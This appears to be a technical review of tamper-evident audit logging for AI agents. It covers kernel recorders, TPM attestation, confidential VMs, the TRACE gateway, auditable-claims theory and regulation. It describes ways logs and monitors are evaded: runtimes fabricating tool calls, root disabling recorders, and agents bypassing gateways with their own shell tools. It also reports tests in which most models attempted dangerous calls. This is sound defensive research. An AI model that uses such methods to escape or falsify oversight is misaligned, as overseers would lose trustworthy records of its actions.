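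The auditor also has to check each event for a claim that explains it. This requires a list of what a test run normally does. For this project, the list might include Python processes, reads within the project folder and writes to a cache. The connection in record 506 isn't on the list. The process tree shows that the connection came from the test run, but "run the test suite" doesn't explain why a test worker would contact that server.

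The connection may be harmless, for instance if a test downloads sample data. The auditor can check which files process 414 opened beforehand and how much data it sent, but can't read the encrypted content. The case would be simpler if the runtime had claimed that the tests used no network, because a single authenticated action can be enough to contradict a claim (*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, 2026).

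The result depends heavily on the list of expected effects. In AEGIS, a person can write the list, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS can't detect a violation in an area the list omits. A list that allows any connection during a test run would have let record 506 pass.

An attacker who controls the runtime can also fabricate a tool call before the connection to explain it. For example, the runtime could submit a call 19 to download test data and give the worker that number. The log would then pass both checks. A separate record of the model's replies, such as the proxy ledger kept by Dai and colleagues, would show that the model never requested call 19.

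### Calls that run at the same time

Agents often run several tools at once, which makes false matches more likely. Suppose one model reply contains two tool calls, call 21 to run the tests and call 22 to install packages. Both start Python within a few milliseconds of each other, and both processes connect to outside servers. The processes descend from the same runtime, and their events follow the same reply. AgentSight's three clues can't separate them unless the arguments show which call started which process.

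If the matching program wrongly assigned the test worker's connection to call 22, the package installation, the suspicious connection would look normal, because an auditor expects downloads during an installation. The opposite mistake, assigning an ordinary download to the test run, would raise a false alarm, but somebody would at least investigate it.

*AgentTriage* (2026), which diagnoses security problems across different runtimes, joins the events of a call only if they share an identifier. Closeness in time, matching tool names and similar text aren't enough. A retry gets a new identifier, so its result can't be confused with the failed attempt's, and *AgentTriage* never assumes that a call with no recorded result was executed. *Cordon* (2026) requires an identifier before an operation with side effects can run. It either rejects tools that can't describe their effects or records them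 as violations.

These identifiers prevent accidental mix-ups, but a compromised runtime can still assign them falsely. The kernel can provide some independent evidence if each call runs in its own group of processes. King and colleagues separated whole sessions this way, giving each its own container and trace. In ten trials with three concurrent sessions each, none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in the wrong session's log. A runtime could similarly start each tool call in a new control group. The kernel would then track which processes belong together, and the auditor would need to trust the runtime only to report which call each group served.

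Separate groups don't work if the runtime keeps one shell open and sends it commands from several calls. They can also be misleading when a call leaves a server running. If call 17 starts a database and call 22 later uses it to delete a table, the database's file operations still carry the number 17, which identifies the call that started the process rather than the one that caused the deletion.

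## What remains exposed to root, to a compromised kernel and to the operator

Matching kernel events to tool calls helps only if the recorder was working and unaltered. Suppose a hostile package in a test suite gains root at 14:00 and takes control of the kernel at 14:20. Records the kernel sealed before 14:00 are still good evidence, but the value of later ones depends on what the attacker could do when they were made. If the operator is dishonest, even the early records may be unreliable, because the operator controlled the machine from the start.

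### What root can switch off

Root can normally turn off kernel auditing, delete the rules that select events, stop auditd or detach an eBPF recorder such as Nitro. These actions don't affect the seals on earlier records.

An administrator can lock the Linux audit configuration with `auditctl -e 2`, usually the last line of the rules file. Until the next restart, the kernel refuses and logs any attempt to change the configuration. The lock doesn't protect auditd or its log files. Root can also edit the rules file and restart the machine, but an unplanned restart is hard to hide if the records go to another machine. Linux has no equally simple lock for eBPF recorders.

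The lock is also useless if root can change the kernel, most obviously by loading a module. Linux can be set to load only modules signed with a key it trusts, which works if the private key is kept off the machine. Some distributions create a signing key on the machine to sign drivers compiled there, and root can use that key to sign any module.

Root could also replace the kernel file and restart the machine. Secure Boot makes this harder because the firmware checks the boot loader's signature before running it, and the boot loader checks the kernel.

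Kernel lockdown closes most of the other routes. According to Gentoo Wiki's *Kernel Lockdown*, its developers wanted to separate being root from being able to run code in kernel mode, which is the line between the root attacker and the kernel attacker. Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)* dates the feature to Linux 5.4. It has two modes:

- *Integrity mode* disables features that let user space modify the running kernel. Root can't load unsigned modules or, as Linux Magazine's *Securing the Linux kernel with lockdown mode* explains, use the kexec function to jump straight into a different kernel.
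- *Confidentiality mode* also stops root from reading secrets out of kernel memory.

Root can raise the level on a running machine but can't lower it, as the source code that Android publishes shows.

Lockdown may not be enabled on a given machine. Arch Linux's *kernel_lockdown(7)* states that it starts automatically when a machine boots with Secure Boot. But the kernel configuration file hosted by TU Dortmund defaults to no lockdown, and the Gentoo page says only that other distributions may enable it under Secure Boot. The file `/sys/kernel/security/lockdown` shows the current mode.

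### Lockdown can also hinder the recorder

Limiting eBPF to privileged users doesn't restrain root, but lockdown does, at least partly. In a discussion of a kernel patch, Garrett (2019) explains that lockdown's confidentiality mode restricts eBPF because some eBPF functions can read kernel memory, including private keys stored there.

Many eBPF recorders use the same functions to read the details of an event. Garrett explains on his blog, mjg59, that the kernel has no good way to mark which parts of its memory contain secrets, so confidentiality mode blocks access to all of it, which interferes with legitimate tracing. An administrator who turns on confidentiality mode to protect a log's keys may stop the recorder from working properly. Integrity mode is less likely to cause this problem, but it leaves the keys readable.

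A recorder compiled into the kernel, like KennyLoggings, doesn't have this conflict. With locked audit rules, signed modules, Secure Boot and confidentiality mode, it could in principle keep sealing records after 14:00 with keys that root can't read. Root could still delete those records but couldn't forge replacements. This would improve on forward security alone, which protects only records from before 14:00.

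These restrictions don't help if the attacker became root through a flaw in the kernel, which is a common way to do it. Such a flaw often also gives the attacker control of the kernel, and then none of the restrictions applies.

### Containers and virtual machines

Container software removes most of root's capabilities, so root inside a container usually can't switch off auditing on the host. But all containers on a machine share one kernel, which handles their system calls directly. A flaw in how it handles one of those calls can let code in a container take control of the kernel that records it, and of the records and keys of every other container. Access to the Docker service usually amounts to root on the host even without such a flaw.

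A virtual machine has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or its virtual devices, to reach the host. The hypervisor and its devices are generally a smaller target than the whole system-call interface. Records that have already reached the host are therefore safer than they would be with a container.

A recorder on the host can capture a container's system calls but not those made inside a virtual machine. Capturing those requires a recorder in the guest's kernel, where root in the guest may be able to stop it. A good arrangement for an agent that needs root is its own virtual machine, with a recorder in the guest kernel that quickly sends its records to the host.

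### After the kernel falls

At 14:20 the attacker gets the same privileges as the recorder. Lockdown can no longer restrict the attacker, who can change the code that enforces it. The attacker can also skip the hooks or seal false records with valid tags, so no check on the log can distinguish true records from false ones after that point.

The tags don't show when the takeover happened. Unless other evidence dates it, such as an odd connection in an external firewall's log, the auditor has to distrust every record after the earliest plausible time. Forwarding records faster doesn't help, because even HardLog's device would store false records as safely as true ones.

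### Recorders below the kernel

A guest kernel can't access the hypervisor's memory. OmniLog's monitor uses this isolation to protect records, but the kernel still produces them. A hypervisor has to observe the guest's effects directly to produce evidence that a compromised kernel can't falsify.

A hypervisor can record network packets, writes to the virtual disk and some changes to memory, but it is hard to work out what they mean, a problem researchers call the semantic gap. When the test runner deletes `results.db`, the hypervisor records the guest writing a few disk blocks. If the disk isn't encrypted inside the guest, software on the host can interpret the file system and determine that the file is gone. To find out which process deleted it, the software has to read the guest kernel's process table, which an attacker who controls that kernel can falsify. A low-level recorder can therefore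 contradict a false history, for instance by showing an upload that the kernel's log omits, but it can rarely replace the kernel's log.

A hypervisor can make the guest kernel's code read-only, so an attacker can't overwrite the recorder's code. The attacker can still change the kernel's data, which may be enough to stop a hook from running.

A separate device on the network cable captures even less, mostly encrypted packets with their destinations and sizes. Its advantage is that it shares no memory or processor with the machine it monitors.

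Moving the recorder lower means trusting the software at that level, and a full hypervisor can be large. seL4 is a much smaller kernel, with roughly 10,000 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. Linux can run as a guest on seL4, with the recorder and its keys in a separate compartment, so that a flaw in Linux doesn't expose the recorder.

seL4's proof applies to particular processors and configurations, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly. It doesn't cover the recorder, the device drivers or the program that presents a virtual machine to Linux. Running a verified kernel beneath Linux protects the log better, but it doesn't close the semantic gap, because a compromised Linux can still supply false information about its own processes.

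### A register that software can only extend

The owner of a machine can replace the hypervisor, or seL4, as easily as the Linux kernel. An auditor who doesn't trust the owner needs evidence from a hardware root of trust, a component that the owner can't reprogram. The most common is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a separate chip or a protected part of the processor.

A TPM contains platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software can't write a chosen value to a register used for recording the boot. It can only submit a measurement `m`, usually the hash of some file or program, and the TPM then computes:

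`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)`

This is the hash chain again, with the latest hash inside the chip. When the machine starts, the register is zero. The firmware measures the boot loader before running it, the boot loader measures the kernel, and so on. Spread over several registers in practice, the sequence is:

```
PCR_1 = H(0     || m_1)     boot loader
PCR_2 = H(PCR_1 || m_2)     kernel
PCR_3 = H(PCR_2 || m_3)     kernel's start-up settings
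```

An operator who boots a kernel with the recorder removed gets a different `m_2`, and would have to break the hash function to return the TPM register to its expected value. The auditor checks the register through remote attestation, a process that proves to an outsider which software a machine started. The auditor sends the TPM a random number, and the TPM signs it and the register values with a private key that doesn't leave the chip. The random number shows that the signature is new.

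Secure Boot blocks unsigned software from starting, but the owner can turn it off. Measurement records what starts without blocking it, so the owner can't easily hide what started.

An auditor could also use the register to catch an operator who runs the agent twice and hands over only the better log. If each run adds its final hash to the same register, the register's value depends on both runs and can't be reproduced from one log. The operator can avoid this by restarting the machine between runs, which resets the register, or by using a second machine for the bad run. A value stored in the TPM's permanent memory survives the restart. To guard against the use of a second machine, the auditor has to know which TPM belongs to the agent.

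An owner also has physical access. A separate TPM chip accepts whatever measurements arrive over its connection to the computer, so someone who can tamper with that connection can supply false ones. On a virtual machine, the TPM is often software run by the cloud provider, so the auditor has to trust the provider instead.

### Why busy logs need batches

TPMs are slow, and one on a separate chip commonly needs milliseconds for each update. For a test run that makes 40,000 system calls, putting every record into a register would take 400 seconds at 10 milliseconds per update, or 40 seconds at one millisecond.

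The kernel can instead chain or tag each record in memory, which takes less than a microsecond, and send only the latest hash to the TPM. With one update for every 1,000 records, the same test run needs 40 updates, or 0.4 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. With one update a second, the TPM is busy 1% of the time no matter how many records the machine produces. An operator could still alter up to a second's worth of records before the next update.

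### Linux's measurements of files

The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) already keeps a list that works much like this. It hashes a file before a program runs or reads it, adds the hash and the file's name to a list in kernel memory, and extends a TPM register with the entry. The auditor receives the list and a signed register value, then recalculates the value from the list. If root has removed an entry, the two values won't match.

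IMA's list records files, whereas an audit log for an agent must record actions. If the agent runs the test suite, the list can show that the machine loaded a particular version of Python, but it has no entry for deleting `results.db` or connecting to a server. If the agent runs the same program fifty times, the list normally contains it once, because IMA measures a file again only when the file has changed. A slow TPM is acceptable here for the same reason.

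Some of an agent's code can also go unmeasured. A commonly used built-in policy measures every program that anyone runs, but it measures other files only when root reads them. Python reads a script as data, so a test script that an agent runs under the developer's account isn't measured unless the administrator adds a rule for it.

After 14:20, a compromised kernel can run one program and submit the hash of another. It can't undo the earlier entries, because the chip's register already includes them. IMA is therefore useful evidence of which recorder and policy files were on the machine at the start, but the record of the agent's actions has to come from the sealed log.

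### What a confidential virtual machine attests

A host can read and change the memory of an ordinary virtual machine. Haddadi (2026) points out that a sufficiently privileged attacker, such as a compromised cloud operator, can silently bypass agent defences that exist only in software. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and shields it from the host. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both provide this protection, and both are types of trusted execution environment.

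The processor also signs a report with a measurement of the guest's memory at launch. That measurement may cover only the virtual firmware, so the auditor needs to know whether it also covers the kernel and the recorder. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, asks providers to allow attestation of the entire trusted computing base. In the same paper, it advises users to adopt the technology only when the benefits exceed the costs and to plan for the remaining risks. Census Labs tested confidential virtual machines on Google's cloud and found parts of the firmware that outsiders couldn't independently verify.

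The attestation report describes the guest at launch, so if an attacker becomes root inside the guest an hour later, a new report will contain the same launch measurement. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes continuous attestation at runtime as still largely undefined.

Guest root can stop the recorder. Unless the guest's software limits who may request signed reports, root can also start a false recorder and get a genuine signature over its key. The report has a field for data that the guest supplies, such as a public key or the hash of a policy, and the processor signs whatever it receives there without checking where it came from.

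The operator can be either the cloud provider or its customer. Confidential virtual machines were built to protect the customer from the provider. In an audit of an agent, however, the customer more often has a motive to lie, and the customer built the guest and knows its root password. The auditor should therefore examine the whole image and check that it has no administrator login, a locked-down kernel and a recorder that starts before the agent. The image must pass this check for a matching measurement to restrict the customer as well as the provider.

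The host can also stop the guest virtual machine, cut its network connection, delete its disk or restore an older copy. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) says that confidential computing removes large classes of threats to cloud workloads but not all of them.

Physical access is the largest gap in attestation when the attacker is the operator. Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof of Cloud* that the threat models of trusted execution environments explicitly exclude attackers with physical access, so customers have to trust the provider not to tamper with the hardware. According to Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, an attack called TEE.fail extracted the signing keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone who holds such a key can sign an attestation report for software that never ran. Attestation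 is therefore more convincing when the agent runs in the data centre of a provider with no stake in the dispute than on a server in the operator's own office.

### TRACE: attested records of tool calls

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a draft standard that applies these methods to agents. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi developed it. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed it to the foundation, which will govern it. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later learned that both organisations had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

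TRACE defines a signed record of an agent's session. The example in AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes these fields:

| Field | Content | Where the information can come from |
|---|---|---|
| `runtime` | Processor platform and launch measurement | The processor's signed report |
| `policy` | Hash of the rules, and whether they were enforced | The attested software that loaded the rules |
| `tool_transcript` | Hash of the list of tool calls, and their number | The attested software that handled the calls |
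| `model` | Provider, name and hash of the weights | For a model run elsewhere, a statement by somebody else |
| `data_class` | A label such as "confidential" | Presumably the operator's own classification |

The third column is an interpretation, and it is stricter than the project's own, which describes every field as independently verifiable. It is hard to see how that holds for the weights in the example, because they belong to a Claude model that Anthropic hosts and doesn't publish, so a customer's machine can't compute their hash. The signature shows that the hash was in the record, but not that this model answered. As with entries that a runtime submits to the kernel, readers need to know which fields the recorder observed and which it only received.

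The reference implementation is a gateway called cMCP. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way for agents to call tools. AgenTrust's *cMCP* (2026) describes the process:

1. The gateway starts and measures its installed code, its policy and its configuration. With AMD or Intel hardware, it puts the resulting hash in the processor's report. With a TPM, it adds the hash to the chip's permanent memory.
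2. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway instead of to the tool.
3. The gateway allows the call, blocks it or removes part of it.
4. It adds the call and the decision to a hash chain.
5. At the end of the session, it signs a record with a key kept inside the protected area.

An operator who swaps the approved policy for a weaker one changes the measured hash. An operator outside the protected area also doesn't have the signing key. PyPI's *cMCP* (2026), the page for an earlier version, emphasises this advantage over software-only logs.

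The agent has to run outside the gateway's virtual machine. If it runs inside as root, the encryption doesn't separate it from the gateway, because both are within the protected area.

The protection also depends on the gateway's settings. In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs a forbidden call but lets it proceed, and in "silent" mode it neither logs nor blocks a violation. By default, an attestation counts as fresh for 24 hours. Without suitable hardware, the gateway runs only in a development mode whose records are signed but have no hardware proof. When choosing hardware automatically, the earlier version tried AMD's and Intel's protection before the TPM. The current version tries the TPM first on most machines, although the project rates the TPM's assurance as only "medium". On a machine that also has AMD's or Intel's protection, the record may therefore rest on the weaker evidence unless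 the operator selects the stronger option.

In the announcement OPAQUE (2026) published on the day of the contribution, its chief executive says people can prove what models and agents "actually did", which is more than the implementation supports. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, more carefully says that a record covers which tools the agent called, how the policy decided each call and which policy was loaded, but not what happened at the tool's end. If the gateway allows a shell command that runs the test suite, the record contains one permitted call and nothing about the deleted `results.db`. An agent that reaches a tool without going through the gateway leaves no record of that call. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, adds that, according to the project's documentation, it doesn't protect against side-channel attacks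 or record a model's chain of thought.

An operator could also withhold the record of a bad session. The record format has a field for an entry in a public log, but in July 2026 Siddique described anchoring every record there as still in progress. The project had checked its AMD and Intel verifiers, but not yet its TPM verifier, against reports from real cloud machines.

TRACE and kernel logging would complement each other. One confidential virtual machine could run the agent on a measured, locked-down kernel that seals its events, while a second virtual machine, also confidential, runs the gateway and records the tool calls. Neither cMCP nor the kernel recorders provides this combination today.

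### Five attackers and four protections

Each column in the table shows one protection by itself. Process separation means the recorder runs under its own account or outside the agent's sandbox. Hardware attestation means a signed measurement of the software at start-up.

| Attacker | Process separation | In-kernel sealing | Outside witness | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled model | Prevents changes to the log unless the model can use root | Reveals changes to sealed records | Reveals changes to records covered by a checkpoint | Shows which recorder started, but doesn't protect its log |
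| Compromised runtime | Protects the log, but the runtime's own reports may be false | Reveals changes to kernel events, but the runtime's reports may be false | Reveals later changes, but not reports that were false from the start | Can reveal altered program files, but not a takeover while the program runs |
| Root attacker | No protection | Protects earlier records from undetected changes; root may stop or forge later ones | Reveals changes up to the last checkpoint | Reveals a different kernel after a restart, but not a recorder that root has stopped |
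| Kernel attacker | No protection | Protects earlier records from undetected changes; no later record is reliable | Reveals changes up to the last checkpoint | Shows which kernel started, but not that someone changed it later |
| Dishonest operator | No protection | No protection if the operator has the starting key | Reveals rewriting up to the last checkpoint, but not actions left out before it | Shows which recorder started, unless the operator attacks the hardware |

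## What an auditor can conclude from a log that verifies

If every tag in a kernel-sealed log is correct, an auditor can conclude that nobody without the keys has changed the sealed records. The agent may still have done something that the log omits. To find out, the auditor needs evidence that didn't come from the company running the agent.

### The audit step by step

1. *Fix the claim.* The auditor and the operator agree which statement the audit will test, for which period, and what would prove it wrong.
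2. *Collect outside evidence.* The auditor gets the checkpoints directly from the witness, preferably before the operator hands over the log. They also need their own copy of the starting key and, if the machine supports attestation, its signed start-up measurements.
3. *Verify the seals.* The auditor recomputes the tags or hashes and compares the log with the checkpoints.
4. *Look for gaps.* Missing record numbers, counts of dropped records, late checkpoints and restarts all need an explanation.
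5. *Compare with independent records.* The auditor looks for log entries without a counterpart elsewhere, and for outside records without a counterpart in the log.

Gaps in time are easy to overlook because the record numbers can continue across them. Suppose the witness received a checkpoint every minute until 18:00, and the next one at 19:40. The first record after the gap is a start-up record from 19:38, and its number follows that of the last record before the gap. The log can't show whether the machine was off for those 98 minutes or running a different kernel without a recorder. A cloud provider's usage data might show that the machine was on. If the model's provider billed the agent's account for requests at 18:30, an agent was running then, though not necessarily on this machine.

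*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with its own verification procedure. The verifier recomputes every hash, checks any signatures, and confirms that each record refers to its predecessor and that the timestamps never go backwards. After a crash, the log needs an extra record to document the gap. None of these checks uses evidence from outside the log, and signatures are optional, so an operator could rebuild an unsigned chain from the beginning and it would pass every check. Sharif recommends storing each session's final hash elsewhere, but the verification procedure doesn't include comparing that hash with the log.

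### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists what the auditor and the operator must agree on at the start. A claim is auditable if it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and a rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of this, so an auditor can't confirm or refute it from any log.

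The researchers adapted this definition from assurance engagements, in which an accountant checks someone else's statement. Before accepting the work, the accountant has to ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. An earlier framework by some of the same researchers, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), judges whether a single action complied with a policy. *Auditable Claims* extends this to statements about many actions, with three possible verdicts:

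- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every action complied.
- *Undecidable*: neither of these holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

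### Why seals can't establish completeness

The paper proves its main result in a simple model. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and can leave actions out but never invents any. An independent writer, which the audited party doesn't control, accurately records whatever passes through it. A decision rule is sound if it never gives a false "supported" or a false "contradicted".

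Two possible histories, which the paper calls worlds, can produce the same log. In the first, the agent sends two messages, both approved. In the second, it also sends a third message without approval and leaves it out of the log. The claim that every message had approval is true in the first world and false in the second, but a rule that reads only the agent's log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so by the paper's lemma on identical records, a sound rule must return "undecidable".

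A corollary generalises the example to show that no sound rule can ever return "supported" if, in every history, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing the independent records. Another corollary applies this to seals. Signatures, hash chains and even outside checkpoints cover only the entries that the audited party submitted, so a log that omits an action still verifies. The experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which a chain over a runtime's own log flagged none of 28 falsified records, fits this result.

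The proofs are short and follow almost directly from the definitions, but they are useful because they rule out stronger cryptography as a remedy. To detect an omitted action, the auditor needs a record that the action would have changed.

One proven violation is enough to contradict a claim, but treating a logged violation as proven assumes that nobody invents actions. A compromised runtime can fabricate entries, so an auditor shouldn't treat a violation as proven if it appears only in the runtime's own log. The corollaries about support don't depend on this assumption, because dropping it only adds to the histories that fit the same records.

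### When the kernel counts as an independent writer

The model in *Auditable Claims* can be used to test whether a kernel log has an independent writer, though the paper doesn't discuss kernel logs. Suppose a company audits its own coding agents, which run without root on machines managed by a separate IT team. The audited party is the agent and its runtime. Neither can change the kernel's records or stop the kernel from making them, so the kernel qualifies as an independent writer.

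A log that verifies could support a claim such as "the agent deleted no files outside its project folder" only if the recorder had hooks on every way of deleting a file and dropped no records. The log would also have to cover work that the agent handed to other services, such as Docker. If the agent becomes root, the kernel may no longer be independent of it.

An auditor can conclude less from the log if the team that runs the agent also administers the machine. That team chooses the kernel and can turn off the recorder, so the kernel log becomes another record written by the audited party. Even with checkpoints and attestation, the team could run the agent on a second machine without a recorder.

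The same kernel log may therefore settle a company's internal audit but leave a customer's complaint against that company undecidable.

### One email claim and five sets of evidence

In the paper's invented teaching example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its document agent sends. The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires the firm's authorization server to issue a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

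Three programs keep the records. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every external delivery. The last column of the table is an inference about what a kernel log on the agent's machine would add.

| Evidence | What the records show | Verdict | What a kernel log would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration only | The agent may email any domain, with an approval step switched on | March claim undecidable | Connections to the mail gateway |
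| Email tx-19 | All three logs agree, and a person approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied | Little |
| Email tx-23 | Someone confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the complete grant log has no grant for it | March claim contradicted | Little |
| Email tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable | Perhaps a connection to the authorization server, but not its reply |
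| A fourth email | The gateway shows four emails and the agent's verified log shows three, but people also use the account | This email undecidable | Whether the agent's processes contacted the gateway at that time |

The kernel log helps most with the fourth email. If the gateway logs each sender's network address and port, the auditor can look for the same connection in the kernel log. A match with a process in the agent's control group would show that the email came from the agent or one of its tools. In that case, if the server log is complete and contains no valid grant for the email, this email would also contradict the claim. If there is no match, a person may have sent the email, but the agent could also have passed it to a local mail service outside its control group.

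To check compliance with P-7, the auditor needs the mail gateway's log, because the policy concerns the recipient and the attachment, and the agent's mail program normally encrypts both before they reach the kernel. To check a claim about deleted files, the auditor would need the kernel log instead.

Even all the logs together can't show what the approver understood. For tx-23, they show only that someone using the employee's account clicked "confirm".

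### Records kept on another host

The mail gateway covers only email. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, presents a gateway for an agent's tool calls in general. It runs on a separate host for which the agent has no credentials, and it works as follows:

1. The user signs each message to the agent with a secret key.
2. The gateway checks the signature and links the session to that user.
3. The agent submits each tool call with the identifier of the latest verified message.
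4. The gateway checks the user's role, the call's arguments and any rate limit.
5. It allows or denies the call and adds the decision to a hash chain.

In tests with 15 language models and eight attack scenarios, 14 of the models attempted at least one dangerous call, and the gateway refused every attempt. Kodathala points out that this is expected, since the policy denies those tools to that user.

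The hash chain matters more to an auditor. The gateway can export the chain's latest hash to outside storage, such as a public log, so that an auditor could detect a later rewrite of the whole database.

This log can count as evidence that no actions are missing only if the agent has no way around the gateway. In Kodathala's tests with two runtimes, the agent's own shell, file and web tools were still switched on, and the model used them without going through the gateway. A safer setup puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway and gives it no access to the host's files. A kernel log would also help, because a recorded shell process with no matching decision at the gateway would reveal a bypass.

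By default, the gateway records decisions rather than effects, so an "allowed" row doesn't prove that an email was sent. The gateway also doesn't protect against its operator, because it holds a copy of each user's secret key and could sign a message in a user's name. Kodathala acknowledges that the log can't convince an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator.

### Deleting personal data from a sealed log

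Audit logs can contain personal data that an organisation later has to delete, but removing a record normally breaks the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the gateway encrypts the message text, arguments and results and stores them in separate columns. Each row's hash covers only the decision and a hash of the content. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted columns, keeps the row and adds a record of the deletion to the chain. An auditor can still verify that the gateway made a particular decision at that point.

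Deleted content can sometimes be recovered, although Kodathala describes it as unrecoverable. The hash of the content remains, so anyone can use it to test a guess at something short, such as an email address. Hashing the content together with a random value and later deleting that value would prevent this. Old backups may also contain the encrypted columns, and the gateway keeps the master key that decrypts them. If each record had its own key, as in Agent Flight Recorder, destroying that key would make every copy of the record unreadable.

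Sharif's format instead replaces the whole record with a "tombstone", which keeps the original record's hash so that the chain can continue. But no hash in the chain covers the tombstone's text. An operator could replace an incriminating record, citing a data protection request, and the chain would still verify. The tombstone also changes the outcome field to "success", even if the original action was refused. An auditor should therefore ask for the deletion request behind each tombstone, or at least for a count of them.

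### The privacy cost of logging a whole machine

A kernel recorder that covers a whole machine also records what its users do. On a developer's laptop, it would log the names of private documents, the servers the developer's browser contacts and every program the developer starts. It usually doesn't record the contents, but a file name like `divorce-lawyer.pdf` reveals private information by itself.

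A gateway that handles only tool calls records nothing about the developer's other work, although the payloads it handles can be more sensitive. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that prompts and replies often contain personal or confidential information (*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, 2026). They want public logs to accept a hash in place of the conversation. Each entry would still reveal that an interaction took place and when.

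Deletion is also harder in the kernel logs. KennyLoggings, QuickLog2 and Nitro compute their tags over the text of each record, so an auditor can't check the tag once a file name has been deleted. With a running tag, one deleted name can make a whole batch impossible to verify. The kernel could instead seal a hash of the sensitive fields, though this adds work for each record. Alternatively, a central store could verify the kernel's seals on arrival and then move the records into a chain with deletable payloads, but later auditors would have to trust that the store checked the seals.

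Recording only the agent's control group keeps the developer's browser and documents out of the log, so it seems the best compromise for most companies. A company whose agent passes jobs to other services would do better to run the agent in its own virtual machine and log all activity on that machine.

### What current rules ask for

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. *Auditable Claims* points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. A log written by the runtime could apparently satisfy the article. The duty depends on what a system is used for, so many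 coding agents probably fall outside it.

The IETF drafts are more specific, but they create no legal duty. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it. Sharif's draft is an individual one, dated August 2026 and expiring in February 2027. It recommends an independent recorder for agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, but agents with weaker identities may log their own actions. The first version, from March, had no section on independent recording.

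Kühlewind and Birkholz go further, stating in an individual draft of September 2026 that accountability requires an independent auditing service. The draft is informational and not meant to become a standard. However, their architecture allows one party to take on several roles, and they acknowledge that it doesn't solve the case where an operator colludes across all the roles.

Two other drafts differ on whom the log should protect against. In IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so the agent can't forge them but the platform can. Another draft submitted to the IETF comes closest to what an auditor needs against a dishonest operator, because it calls for evidence that reveals omissions and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation.

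The draft on agent identity, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has more standing because an IETF working group adopted it. In September 2026 the group replaced it with a draft called AI Identity Management System (AIMS). According to *Auditable Claims*, AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields leave out arguments such as an email's recipient. An auditor couldn't check policy P-7 with those fields alone. *Auditable Claims* recommends that standards name a second writer for every class of consequential action, which suggests that AIMS doesn't do so yet.

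ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a final draft in September 2026. *Auditable Claims* was written without access to that draft or to prEN 18229-1, a European draft on the same subject, so it remains open whether either will require an independent recorder.

Article 12 does not require a recorder in the kernel, and neither do the drafts by Sharif and by Kühlewind and Birkholz. Sharif's examples of independent recorders are gateways, separate processes and external monitoring systems. A customer who wants kernel records therefore has to ask for them in the contract, which should also state who controls the machine and who holds the checkpoints.
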